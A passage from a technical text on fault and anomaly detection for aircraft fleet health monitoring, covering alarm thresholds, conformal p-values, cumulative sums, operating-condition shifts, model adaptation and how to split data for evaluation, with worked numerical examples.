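Changes to maintenance codes can make an old fault look new, as when the workshop splits the code for engine vibration into two new ones. They can also hide a new fault if the workshop reuses a retired code for it. Missing entries need their own category, because a program that treats a blank as "no fault" will count unrecorded faults as healthy cases. Gaps and doubtful entries can be common, as in the airliner cooling-unit records.

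A program can look for new complaints by comparing each entry with all the earlier ones and flagging it if even the closest match is poor. Suppose the first cracked gear tooth produces the entry "grinding noise from gearbox on shutdown", and the closest earlier entry is "grinding noise from wheel on landing". The entries share four of their six words, so their similarity is 0.67, although the faults are unrelated.

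Giving rare words more weight helps. A common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of entries in the log and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the log has 10,000 entries, and "from" and "on" appear in 5,000 each, "noise", "wheel" and "landing" in 500 each, and "grinding", "gearbox" and "shutdown" in 50 each. The similarity is now the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, and it falls to 0.52.

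Language models can also turn each entry into a vector that reflects its meaning, and this handles synonyms better. The vectors for the gearbox and wheel complaints may still be close together, because both complaints describe grinding. A single unusual entry may just be a misspelling. Several entries that resemble one another but no older entries are better evidence of a new fault, especially if they come from different aircraft, and an engineer should read them together.

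### Why a language model may choose a familiar category

Many organisations would want a language model to sort complaints into existing categories, such as "engine vibration", "oil leak" and "wheel or brake". If the model could write any answer for the grinding gearbox, it might give these three labels probabilities of 0.04%, 0.02% and 2%, with most of the remainder on answers that mention the gearbox. If the software allows only the three labels and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, "wheel or brake" gets 2/2.06, or 97%. The 97% shows only that the other two labels fit even worse.

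There is little reason to trust that confidence as a warning. In tests by Li and colleagues, a language model's confidence scores detected sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection no better than chance. Adding a "none of these" category should help, but the invented answers that Arunan and colleagues found suggest that models will not always use it when they should. Their questions were about images, so a fleet operator would need to test this on its own log, for example by removing one known category from the list and counting how many of that category's complaints the model assigns to another.

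The similarity check should run on the mechanic's original words, before the model assigns a category. The database should also keep those words. If it stores only the category "wheel or brake", a later search for gearbox complaints will miss the first one.

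## Setting the alarm threshold

All the methods so far give a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be before someone inspects the aircraft. This is hard because a fleet produces many healthy readings and few faults.

### Why most alarms are false

The invented fleet records 40 indicators on each of its 15,000 flights a year, which gives 600,000 readings. If engineers set limits that 0.1% of healthy readings exceed, they will get about 600 false alarms a year. Suppose six faults develop that year and the detector catches five, with one alarm each. Then only five of about 605 alarms, or 0.8%, are real.

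For half the alarms to be real, no more than five healthy readings in 600,000 could exceed their limits, a false-alarm rate of one in 120,000. Limits that strict would probably miss some of the five faults.

Frequent sampling increases the number of false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses the same 0.1% rate and notes that, with a reading every ten seconds, this produces a false alarm about every three hours.

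### Percentiles, assumed distributions and extreme values

The simplest limit is a percentile of the healthy scores. With 15,000 reference flights, a 0.1% limit is the score that only 15 exceed. This method doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution, but the limit depends on those 15 flights, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be a quarter higher or lower than intended. A single aircraft's 250 flights a year are too few to estimate a 0.1% limit.

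Engineers can instead assume a distribution and set the limit a fixed number of standard deviations above the average. *Flight-State-Driven Threshold Optimization Framework for Rotorcraft HUMS* (2025) removes extreme spikes from the data and then uses five standard deviations. If the fleet's readings followed a normal distribution, this limit would give one false alarm about every six years. If they followed an exponential distribution, which has a much longer tail, it would give nearly 1,500 a year.

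Real indicators can be far from normally distributed. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), a report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, found that a single normal distribution fit vibration indicators from Super Puma helicopters poorly, partly because gearboxes of the same type differed so much.

Extreme-value theory avoids assuming a shape for all the data and fits a curve only to the highest scores. In the peaks-over-threshold method, engineers choose a preliminary limit u and record by how much each higher score exceeds it. According to *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024), these excesses tend to follow a generalised Pareto distribution when u is high. The alarm limit is then

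T = u + (σ/ξ)[(q/α)^ξ − 1],

where q is the share of healthy scores above u, α is the false-alarm rate that the engineers want, σ describes the spread of the excesses and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes T = u + σ ln(q/α).

Suppose 2% of healthy flights score above 60, and σ is 5. The limits are:

| False-alarm rate wanted | Limit if ξ = 0 | Limit if ξ = 0.2 |
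|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75 | 81 |
| 0.001% | 98 | 149 |

The two tails give similar limits at 0.1%, where there are still some reference flights. At 0.001%, the 15,000 flights provide almost no direct evidence, so the limit depends heavily on the estimate of ξ.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 excesses. A single aircraft in the invented fleet would need six years to make the 1,500 flights this requires. The spacecraft method regularly recalculates its limit and lets it change by at most 5% each time. This prevents sudden jumps, but the limit can still rise along with a slow fault that gets into the data used for recalculation.

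Unrecorded faults in the reference data also distort the tail. In the first helicopter trial, the engineers removed the most extreme scores before fitting an extreme-value distribution, because some were definite anomalies. *FourStat* (2026) describes a related method that fits the distribution to the highest score in each block of data, such as each month's flying.

### Choosing a limit by cost

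None of these methods shows what false-alarm rate to aim for. One way to choose is to compare the expected costs. Suppose an inspection costs $1,000 and keeps the aircraft on the ground for a day, which costs another $2,000. A fault that the detector misses costs an extra $400,000 in repairs and 50 days on the ground, or $500,000 in total. With six faults a year, three possible limits might perform like this:

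| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Faults caught | Cost of alarms | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 5 | $1,815,000 | $500,000 | $2,315,000 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 4 | $192,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,192,000 |
| 0.001% | 6 | 2 | $24,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,024,000 |

The middle limit is the cheapest of the three. Loosening it to 0.1% adds 541 alarms, which cost $1,623,000 and find one more fault, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs more than that. If a missed fault costs $5 million, the 0.1% limit becomes the cheapest.

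An inspection pays for itself if it has at least a 0.6% chance of finding a fault (3,000/500,000). Only one in 541 of the extra alarms at the loosest limit is real (0.2%), so inspecting them does not pay for itself. The average share of real alarms would be misleading here, because 0.8% of all alarms at that limit are real, which is above the 0.6% needed.

The weakest part of the calculation is the number of faults caught, because engineers can seldom measure it. Simulations may overestimate it. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, the classical methods had a detection rate of 1.00 for six of seven disturbances. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance.

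### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any detector's score into a statement about false alarms, without assuming a distribution. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Divide the healthy reference flights into two parts.
2. Train the detector on the first part only.
3. Use it to score the n flights in the second part.
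4. Score the new flight, and count how many of the n flights score at least as high.
5. Calculate p = (count + 1)/(n + 1), and raise an alarm if p is no larger than the chosen rate α.

For example, if four of 999 held-out flights score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The new flight would trigger an alarm at a limit of 1% but not at 0.1%.

The method works because a healthy new flight should be no different from the held-out flights. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of being in the top five. This requires the flights to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If they are, the chance that a healthy flight triggers an alarm is at most α, whatever detector the engineers use.

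This guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every flight a random score would satisfy it but be no better than chance at finding faults. The probability that an aircraft is faulty depends on how common faults are, so a p-value of 0.5% doesn't mean a 99.5% chance of a fault.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the reference sets the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out how much the real false-alarm rate can vary. With 1,600 held-out flights and a limit of 1%, the real rate has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%. They also provide a correction that makes the p-values valid for a particular reference set with, say, 90% confidence. The correction makes the detector less sensitive. With 1,000 held-out flights, for instance, it raises the smallest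 possible p-value from about 0.1% to 0.46%.

### Testing 2,400 readings a day

Even without the correction, a p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out flights. If engineers held out a year of one aircraft's flights, 250 in total, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/251, or 0.4%, so an alarm with a limit of 0.1% would never trigger.

The problem grows with the number of readings. On a day when all 60 aircraft fly once, the fleet produces 2,400 readings. If the engineers want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm that day, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the readings, so a reading triggers an alarm only if its p-value is 0.05/2,400, or 1/48,000, or less. A p-value that low requires 47,999 held-out flights, which would take the whole fleet more than three years to fly. Collecting that many flights in each of the 36 groups of operating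 conditions would take about 115 years.

If the engineers combine the 40 indicators into one score per flight, they test 60 scores a day instead of 2,400 readings and need only 1,199 held-out flights, about a month of fleet flying. But a combined score can miss a fault that affects only one indicator, as the Mahalanobis distance did.

Another option is to accept some false alarms, provided they make up a small share of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counting a day without alarms as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below α by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

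p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.

It then flags the k readings with the smallest p-values. If one fault affects ten indicators, their p-values need to be no higher than 10 × 0.05/2,400, or 1/4,800, which takes 4,799 held-out flights instead of the 47,999 required with Bonferroni. If the fault affects only one indicator, it still takes 47,999.

Faucher (2026), in *TRACE-C*, met this limit when looking for unusual two-hour periods in data from Great Britain's electricity grid. In the second half of 2019, the most unusual of 2,208 periods was during Storm Atiyah and had a p-value of 0.00035. To be flagged on its own, it would have needed a p-value of 0.000023 or lower, and the procedure flagged nothing. As a fallback, the program flagged only periods that scored higher than every earlier one. This rule flagged Storm Atiyah but nothing in all of 2020, probably because the earlier high scores were so hard to beat.

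A low false discovery rate is less reassuring when a fleet has few faults. On a day when every aircraft is healthy, any alarm is false. If the rate is limited to 5% each day and the fleet flies about 250 days a year, it could have false alarms on 12 or 13 days but only five or six real faults. More than half the year's alarms could then be false, even though the procedure worked as intended every day. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises existing methods for controlling only the average share of false alarms, and develops bounds on the actual share.

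### When readings depend on one another

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values for new flights are dependent, even if the flights themselves are independent, because they all come from the same reference set. If the held-out flights in that set happen to have low scores, every new flight looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, provided the healthy new cases are independent of one another and of the reference data.

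The fleet's readings do not meet that condition because the 40 indicators on a flight share the same weather and engine power, and one aircraft's flights resemble each other from day to day. A hot afternoon might raise ten temperature readings together, and the procedure relaxes its limit when many readings are unusual at once. Using one score per flight removes the dependence between indicators but not between flights.

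Combining p-values can make the error much larger. Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains anything unusual, adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues calculated that if a batch is three times the size of the held-out set, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20.5%, even when the flights themselves are independent. They also provide a correction.

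### Waiting for a second reading

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the same indicator exceeds its limit repeatedly. With a two-out-of-three rule and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, the chance that at least two of three healthy readings exceed the limit is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³,

or about three in a million. Over 600,000 readings, that reduces 600 false alarms to about 2, if the errors are independent. If instead each false exceedance had a 20% chance of recurring on the next flight, for example because the hot weather lasted, there would be about 120 false alarms a year from consecutive flights alone.

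Some systems apply a similar rule within a flight. In the rotorcraft study, the HUMS logged an exceedance only after a second one occurred. This is faster than waiting for another flight, but readings taken minutes apart are more likely to share an error.

### Cumulative sums

A persistence rule ignores readings just below the limit, so it can miss a slow drift for a long time. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, recommends cumulative sums mainly for gradual shifts. If zₜ is the standardised reading on flight t, the sum is

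Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

starting from zero, with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. Readings more than k standard deviations above average increase the sum, and lower readings reduce it. The software vendor SigmaXL gives k = 0.5 and h = 5 as default settings, which suit a shift of one standard deviation.

The worn bearing that raised vibration by 0.01 mm/s per flight never triggered an alarm when engineers compared each flight with the previous 20. Suppose they use a fixed baseline instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm/s, and ignore random scatter. The sum would then pass 5 after 32 flights, while vibration itself would take 93 flights to reach a 0.1% limit.

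However, the default settings would produce too many false alarms. If healthy readings are independent and normally distributed, each indicator gives a false alarm about every 930 flights, or about 640 a year across the fleet. Engineers can choose h and k from the average run length, the expected number of readings before an alarm. According to the software company SAS, this should be long when the process is normal and short after a shift. Raising h to 10.8 cuts the false alarms to about 2 a year and delays the alarm for the worn bearing by only eight flights, to flight 40.

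Conformal p-values can accumulate across flights in a similar way. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product, called a martingale, which starts at 1. One version multiplies the product after each flight by 0.5/√p, where p is that flight's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so three such flights in a row raise it from 1 to 125, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by 29%. If the p-values are valid at every step, the product for a healthy aircraft has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts.

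That condition is hard to meet. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) found that the number of alarms stayed within the expected limit when the p-values were independent. It concludes that engineers with dependent data must either restore exchangeability or use a method designed for dependence.

### Lasting sensor errors

Persistence rules and cumulative sums remove errors that come and go, but a faulty sensor can repeat the same error on every flight. If a vibration sensor in the invented fleet starts reading 2 mm/s too high, it satisfies the two-out-of-three rule on the second flight and every flight after that. Left unfixed for a year, it could cause 249 alarms, compared with about 2 from random errors in the whole fleet. A cumulative sum also responds to much smaller errors. An offset of 0.3 mm/s, perhaps from a replacement sensor, would push it past 10.8 after 22 flights.

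In the helicopter trials, the system raised an alert when three of the last four points were beyond the limit. The first six-month trial still produced 1,484 alerts in 9,951 flying hours, or one every 6.7 hours. In most cases, a few aircraft with persistent anomalies accounted for the majority of alerts. In six example cases, the new system found a fault that the existing HUMS had missed. Five of these faults were in the monitoring equipment. One was in a data-processing unit, and when engineers moved the unit to another helicopter, the alerts moved with it.

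In the second trial, raising the alert limit would have cut the alerts from 1,509 to 587, and 14 of the 15 example cases would still have triggered an alert. This is weak evidence that the higher limit would miss few faults, because the system had already flagged most of the examples, and several had no confirmed cause.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for more evidence does little harm if a fault develops slowly. In a test on old records, the helicopter system flagged a cracked gear about 40 flying hours before the gearbox was removed, so waiting another flight or two would have made little difference.

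A two-out-of-three rule is more likely than a single-reading alarm to miss a fast fault. Suppose a bearing exceeds its limit on half its flights, at random, and fails on the fourth flight after the damage begins. An alarm on a single reading would catch the fault in time in 87.5% of cases, and a two-out-of-three rule in 50%. If a missed fault costs $500,000, the rule adds an expected cost of $187,500 for each fault of this kind, while saving about $1.8 million a year in inspections. If a missed fault costs $5 million, the added expected cost of one fault of this kind a year is enough to cancel the saving.

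Engineers can reduce the risk by setting a moderate limit that triggers an alarm only after repeated readings and a much higher limit that triggers one after a single flight. Neither limit would have helped with the UPS MD-11, whose recorded engine data looked normal until about 20 seconds before the recording ended.

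## Telling a new operating condition from a fault

An alarm that persists for weeks is probably not random error, but it may still have a harmless cause. Suppose exhaust temperature in cruise averages 610 °C in the invented fleet's reference data, with a standard deviation of 10 °C. Three aircraft start reading 640 °C, one because it moved to a hot airfield, one because its new mission needs more power, and one because its compressor is worn. A fourth reads 580 °C because its freshly overhauled engine runs cooler. All four are three standard deviations from the average, so a squared distance gives each a score of 9, but only the aircraft with the worn compressor has a fault.

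Faults and operating conditions can also affect each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) that a fault can change how a machine vibrates and transmits load, so that its actual operating condition differs from the one its operators set. A method that removes all effects of the operating condition from the data may therefore also remove evidence of the fault.

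### Comparing only like conditions

The simplest remedy is to set a separate alarm limit for each operating condition. This requires a record of the operating condition and enough healthy flights under each one. Engineers who have already grouped their reference flights by condition can set a limit for each group.

Suppose healthy flights score 10 at low power and 20 at high power, and a fault adds 4 to either score. At each power level, faulty flights always score higher than healthy ones, so the AUROC is 1. If engineers pool the two power levels in groups of equal size, healthy flights at high power (20) outscore faulty ones at low power (14). This puts a quarter of the healthy-faulty pairs in the wrong order and lowers the AUROC to 0.75.

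*Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a small electric motor. The AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each of 14 speeds, but only 0.68 over all speeds together. With a separate, adjustable limit for each speed, the detector had a detection rate of 95% and precision of 86%.

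A new condition has no reference group yet. Jensen and colleagues start with limits based on healthy data from other conditions, and assume that a machine that was healthy just before the change is still healthy just after it. This assumption is reasonable on a test bench but riskier for an old aircraft, because the first aerobatic flights may make an existing crack grow.

### Modelling the effect of conditions

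When conditions vary continuously, a residual model can replace the groups. Suppose the average of 610 °C applies when the outside air is at 15 °C, and each extra degree raises exhaust temperature by 1.5 °C. The model then predicts 640 °C at 35 °C, so the aircraft at the hot airfield has a residual of zero. The aircraft with the worn compressor, flying in air at 15 °C, has a residual of 30 °C, which is six standard deviations if healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 5 °C.

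The model is reliable only in conditions that the reference data cover. If the data stop at 25 °C, and the engine's reading actually rises by 3 °C for each degree above that, a healthy engine at 35 °C will read 655 °C. This is 15 °C above the model's prediction, a residual of three standard deviations, which is enough to cause a false alarm.

Jensen and colleagues try to avoid this problem by predicting one kind of sensor data from the others, such as vibration from electric current. They expect these relationships to change less with load than the readings do. In one test, they trained the network on a healthy motor at no load and 25% load, then used it to look for a broken rotor bar. The table gives the AUROC at higher loads.

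| Load | Predicting one kind of sensor from others | All sensors in one autoencoder | Best single kind of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the healthy motor usually scored as more abnormal than the faulty one. The new method avoided this, but at full load it was not much better than guessing. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the training data omitted only the 25% and 75% loads, which suggests that recording data under more operating conditions can provide much of the same improvement.

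### Removing variation that healthy aircraft share

Engineers can also filter out the effect of the weather without measuring it, provided the reference data include enough of it. Deraemaeker and Worden (2018), in *A comparison of linear approaches to filter out environmental effects*, explain why the Mahalanobis distance does this automatically. Correlated indicators can be rewritten as uncorrelated combinations, the principal components. If aᵢ is the new flight's distance from the average along component i, and σᵢ² is that component's variance in the reference data, then

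D² = Σ aᵢ²/σᵢ².

When weather moves many indicators together, one principal component has a large variance. The score divides by that variance, so further movement in the same direction adds little to it.

Suppose hot weather raises exhaust and oil temperature equally. The component in which they rise together has a standard deviation of 15 °C over a full year but 5 °C in winter alone. The component in which they move apart has a standard deviation of 2 °C in both periods. The table shows D² for three changes; the usual limit is 13.8.

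| Change | Full year of reference data | Winter data only |
|---|---|---|
| Hot afternoon, both temperatures up 20 °C | 3.6 | 32 |
| Compressor wear, both up 20 °C | 3.6 | 32 |
| Blocked oil cooler, oil temperature up 20 °C | 51 | 58 |

With a full year of data, the hot afternoon no longer causes a false alarm, but the compressor wear goes undetected too. No limit on the distance can separate the first two rows, because both have the same pair of temperatures. To tell them apart, engineers need another measurement, such as outside air temperature. The blocked oil cooler is easy to detect because it breaks the usual relationship between the temperatures.

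Principal component analysis and factor analysis can remove the shared variation explicitly. Factor analysis describes the indicators as the combined effect of a few hidden causes plus a remainder, and engineers monitor the remainder. Deraemaeker and Worden compared both methods with the plain Mahalanobis distance on a 36 kg wooden bridge in a laboratory and got very similar results.

The experimenters imitated damage by adding masses of 23.5 to 193.7 grams. Changes in temperature and humidity altered one of the bridge's natural frequencies about ten times as much as the masses did. When the reference data were the first 300 or 1,000 of the 1,880 healthy measurements, some later healthy measurements scored as high as those from the damaged bridge. When the reference data included all 1,880, the measurements from the damaged bridge scored clearly higher than the healthy ones.

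Another test used a random 80% of the healthy measurements as reference data. The detector found every added mass and raised only one false alarm on the healthy measurements held out from the same period. But the held-out measurements came from the same spells of weather as the reference data, which made the test easier. After the experimenters removed the masses, the bridge's score was still slightly above the limit, about as high as with the smallest mass. Deraemaeker and Worden think the reference data probably did not include the full range of conditions.

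The filter also needs enough indicators that respond differently to weather and damage. Cutting the measurements from 261 values to 135 or 90 made the smallest mass undetectable.

### Borrowing from similar aircraft

If several aircraft meet the new condition together, engineers can compare how much each one's readings have changed from its own earlier average. Suppose 20 of the fleet's aircraft move to a hot airfield. In the first week, exhaust temperature rises by an average of 30 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C between aircraft, but on aircraft 12 it rises by 45 °C. That is three standard deviations above the average rise, and engineers can detect it without data from earlier hot-weather flights.

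Comparing aircraft with one another is especially useful in wartime, when peacetime reference data may no longer apply. However, it cannot reveal a problem that affects every aircraft equally, such as contaminated fuel.

*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) describes earlier methods that divide a fleet into groups of similar machines. These methods fail if a machine has no close match, which is a real possibility in a fleet whose aircraft have had different repairs over decades.

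### Machine sounds in familiar and shifted conditions

DCASE, a yearly competition in sound analysis, includes a task that tests how well detectors of machine faults cope when they have very few examples of a new condition. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) explains this year's rules. For each machine, competitors get 990 healthy recordings from a familiar condition and ten from a shifted one, which may differ in speed, load or background noise. The detector must use one alarm threshold for both, without knowing which condition a test recording comes from.

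The organisers supply a simple autoencoder as a baseline. The table gives its AUROC when healthy recordings come from each condition.

| Machine | Familiar condition | Shifted condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car, recorded directly | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Toy car, simulated mix of machine and noise | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Bearing | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Fan | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Gearbox | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Slide rail | 0.67 | 0.45 |
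| Valve | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.53 |

For the directly recorded toy car, a healthy recording from the shifted condition scored as more abnormal than a faulty one in 62% of pairs. The organisers' second version measures each recording's distance from the normal errors of each condition and keeps the smaller one. It raised the average for the shifted condition only to 0.55, perhaps because ten recordings are too few to describe normal errors.

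In the final DCASE results, which covered five other machines, the winning system scored 70.2 and the baseline 59.8. Guessing scores about 50. Nearly half the teams did not beat the baseline. The score combines both conditions and gives extra weight to low false-alarm rates, so it does not show how much of the winner's gain came from the shifted recordings. The winner caught every faulty recording of a dust blower, but about 39% of its alarms for that machine were false, even though half the test recordings were faulty.

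*The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scores a recording by nearest-neighbour distance and adjusts for local density, much like the local outlier factor. Without the adjustment, a healthy recording from the shifted condition would look abnormal only because it has few neighbours.

The system also uses a second microphone, placed farther from the machine, to identify background noise. With one network, this raised the score on the practice machines from 60.3 to 63.2. Most of the gain came from the valve, whose score rose from 66.6 to 93.3. The winning system still scored only 54.1 on the directly recorded toy car, compared with 61.3 for the better baseline. On an aircraft, the equivalent of the second microphone would be a vibration sensor on the airframe, far enough from the engine to record mainly background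 vibration.

### Adapting the model during use

Ten examples may be too few, but every flight adds more, so a model can keep learning from them. But nobody has labelled the new readings, and some may be faulty.

Updating a classifier carelessly can make it less accurate than not updating it at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*, trained a fault classifier on a laboratory motor at two loads, then tested it at two new loads. For one fault, in which the rotor turns off-centre, the classifier was 87% to 98% accurate without updates. When it learned from its own confident labels, accuracy fell to between 43% and 70%. In the tests where 70% of the readings were healthy, accuracy was almost exactly 70%, which is what a classifier would score by labelling every reading healthy. Mixing stored examples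 from the original training data into each update raised accuracy to at least 99%. However, both new loads were between the two training loads, so the change was mild.

Other recent methods use different protections:

| Method | What changes during use | How it avoids learning from faults |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | The average and standard deviation behind each condition's alarm limit | Ignores scores above a second limit, which is no higher than the alarm limit |
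| Sun and Fink | A small network that corrects a fixed autoencoder's predictions | Bases the correction on control settings, not on the sensors it monitors for faults |
| Liu and colleagues | A copy of the fault classifier | Uses a reading only if the original classifier is over 90% confident and the reading is consistent with the previous 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | The fault classifier itself | Uses only confident labels, mixed with stored training examples |

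Sun and Fink tested their method on an industrial-scale rig at Cranfield University that pumps air, water and oil. Averaged over six faults, the F1 score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, but the AUROC rose only from 0.74 to 0.79. For a blocked air line, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70 while the AUROC stayed at 0.61. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from scores that suited the alarm threshold better, rather than scores that separated healthy from faulty readings more clearly. The gain was larger on a second set of flow data, where the AUROC for diverted flow rose from 0.50 to 0.78.

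The method assumes that a change in the control settings is not itself a sign of a fault. In an aircraft, throttle position would be a suitable setting, but fuel flow would not, because a fault can change it. Fuel flow is a poor input to a residual model for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a laboratory gearbox and motor, each with three known faults. A standard classifier that was never updated was 81.5% accurate on the gearbox and 81.0% on the motor, while their method reached 91.8% and 90.7%. About half the gearbox gain came from better training beforehand, since their classifier reached 86.8% without updates. The weakest result was for a motor with an unbalanced electricity supply at the highest load, where accuracy rose from 37% to 72%.

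They leave unknown faults to future work. The invented fleet's classifier labelled a cracked gear tooth "unbalanced shaft" with a probability of 99.88%, which would pass a 90% confidence test. The check against recent readings might reject the first few faulty readings, but after 50 it would be comparing the fault with earlier readings of the same fault. The copy would then learn the wrong label. An operator may also need approval before changing a model in service.

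### How a moving baseline hides wear

Any detector that keeps adjusting its idea of normal can miss slow wear, as the comparison with the previous 20 flights did. A common rule, which Jensen and colleagues use for their alarm limits, moves the baseline μ a fraction α of the way to each new reading x:

μₖ = (1 − α)μₖ₋₁ + αxₖ.

Suppose wear raises an indicator by 0.02 standard deviations per flight, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations above the baseline. The table compares a fixed baseline with one that moves 1% of the way toward each new reading. It leaves out random scatter.

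| Flight | Height above fixed baseline | Height above moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With the fixed baseline, the indicator reaches the alarm limit at flight 150. The moving baseline follows the wear and never falls more than two standard deviations (0.02/0.01) behind, so the alarm never sounds, even after two years of flying, when the indicator is ten standard deviations above its original level. In general, an alarm with this moving baseline misses any wear slower than 3α standard deviations per flight.

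Random scatter would push some readings over the limit, eventually about one in six. But that rate would stay constant while the part kept wearing, so the alarms would not show that the wear was getting worse. If the detector also updates its standard deviation, as in Jensen and colleagues' method, it treats the gap as extra scatter. The estimated standard deviation grows from 1 to about 2.2, the limit rises to 6.7 above the baseline, and the alarms almost disappear. Jensen and colleagues' tests on broken rotor bars could not reveal this problem, because the damage was constant within each experiment.

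A slower baseline helps somewhat. If it moves 0.5% of the way toward each new reading, the alarm sounds at flight 277, but the baseline also takes about 138 flights to absorb half of a harmless change, instead of 69. The system could also stop updating the baseline whenever a reading is more than 1.5 standard deviations above it. The alarm then sounds at flight 213, but a harmless jump of four standard deviations would cause alarms indefinitely.

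It is safer to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. If only a moving baseline is possible, engineers can limit how far it moves without their approval. With a limit of one standard deviation, the alarm in this example would sound at flight 200.

### Does the change follow the aircraft, the part, the sensor or the mission?

When the data fit both a fault and a new operating condition, engineers can change one thing at a time and see whether the unusual reading changes too.

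| Test | If the unusual reading moves or disappears | If it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the old mission again | The mission or climate affects the reading | Suspect the aircraft, part or sensor |
| Swap the sensor and its cable | Suspect the sensor or cable | Suspect the part or aircraft |
| Move the part to another aircraft | Suspect the part | Suspect the mounting, wiring or airframe |

The mission test should come first because the flights it needs may already be recorded. It cannot rule out a fault by itself, since some faults show only under heavy load. A crack, for example, might affect the readings in hard turns but not in gentle flight. Engineers should also check whether other aircraft on the new mission show the same change.

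Smaller changes take more flights to confirm. If vibration has risen by 1 mm/s and normally varies by 0.3 mm/s from flight to flight, the average of four flights after a swap has a standard error of 0.15 mm/s, which is precise enough. A rise of 0.2 mm/s would take about 20 flights to confirm at three standard errors.

Removing and refitting a part can itself change the readings, as the tests with wing panels showed. If a swap gives an unclear result, the mechanic can put the original part back and see whether the old reading returns. The workshop should avoid replacing a sensor on the same day as an engine overhaul, because engineers could not tell which job had changed the reading. If both have to happen together, a few flights with the old and new sensors side by side would separate the effects of the two jobs.

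## Testing a detector with few recorded failures

Swapping parts can explain one puzzling alarm, but before engineers rely on a detector, they need to know how many faults it will catch and how many false alarms it will raise. With only about six faults a year in the invented fleet, a careless test can easily produce an impressive but unreliable figure.

A sound test has four stages. Engineers split the old records by aircraft and date, hold out whole fault types and operating conditions, add artificial faults, and then run the detector alongside current practice without acting on its alerts.

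### Splitting by aircraft and date

The simplest test is to train a model on a random 80% of flights and test it on the rest. But flights by the same aircraft resemble each other, so the training data will contain near-copies of the test flights. If aircraft 12 made ten flights with a worn bearing, the model can learn to recognise aircraft 12 instead of the fault.

In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on three public collections of bearing vibration recordings. They kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so differences in training could not explain the results. The table gives AUROC.

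| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Some or all from training bearings, in a different condition | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The "different condition" was a new load or speed or, in the Ottawa data, a more severe fault. Splitting by operating condition is therefore not enough if the same bearings appear in both the training and test data. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no splitting method. Sixteen of the 18 reported results of 98% or better.

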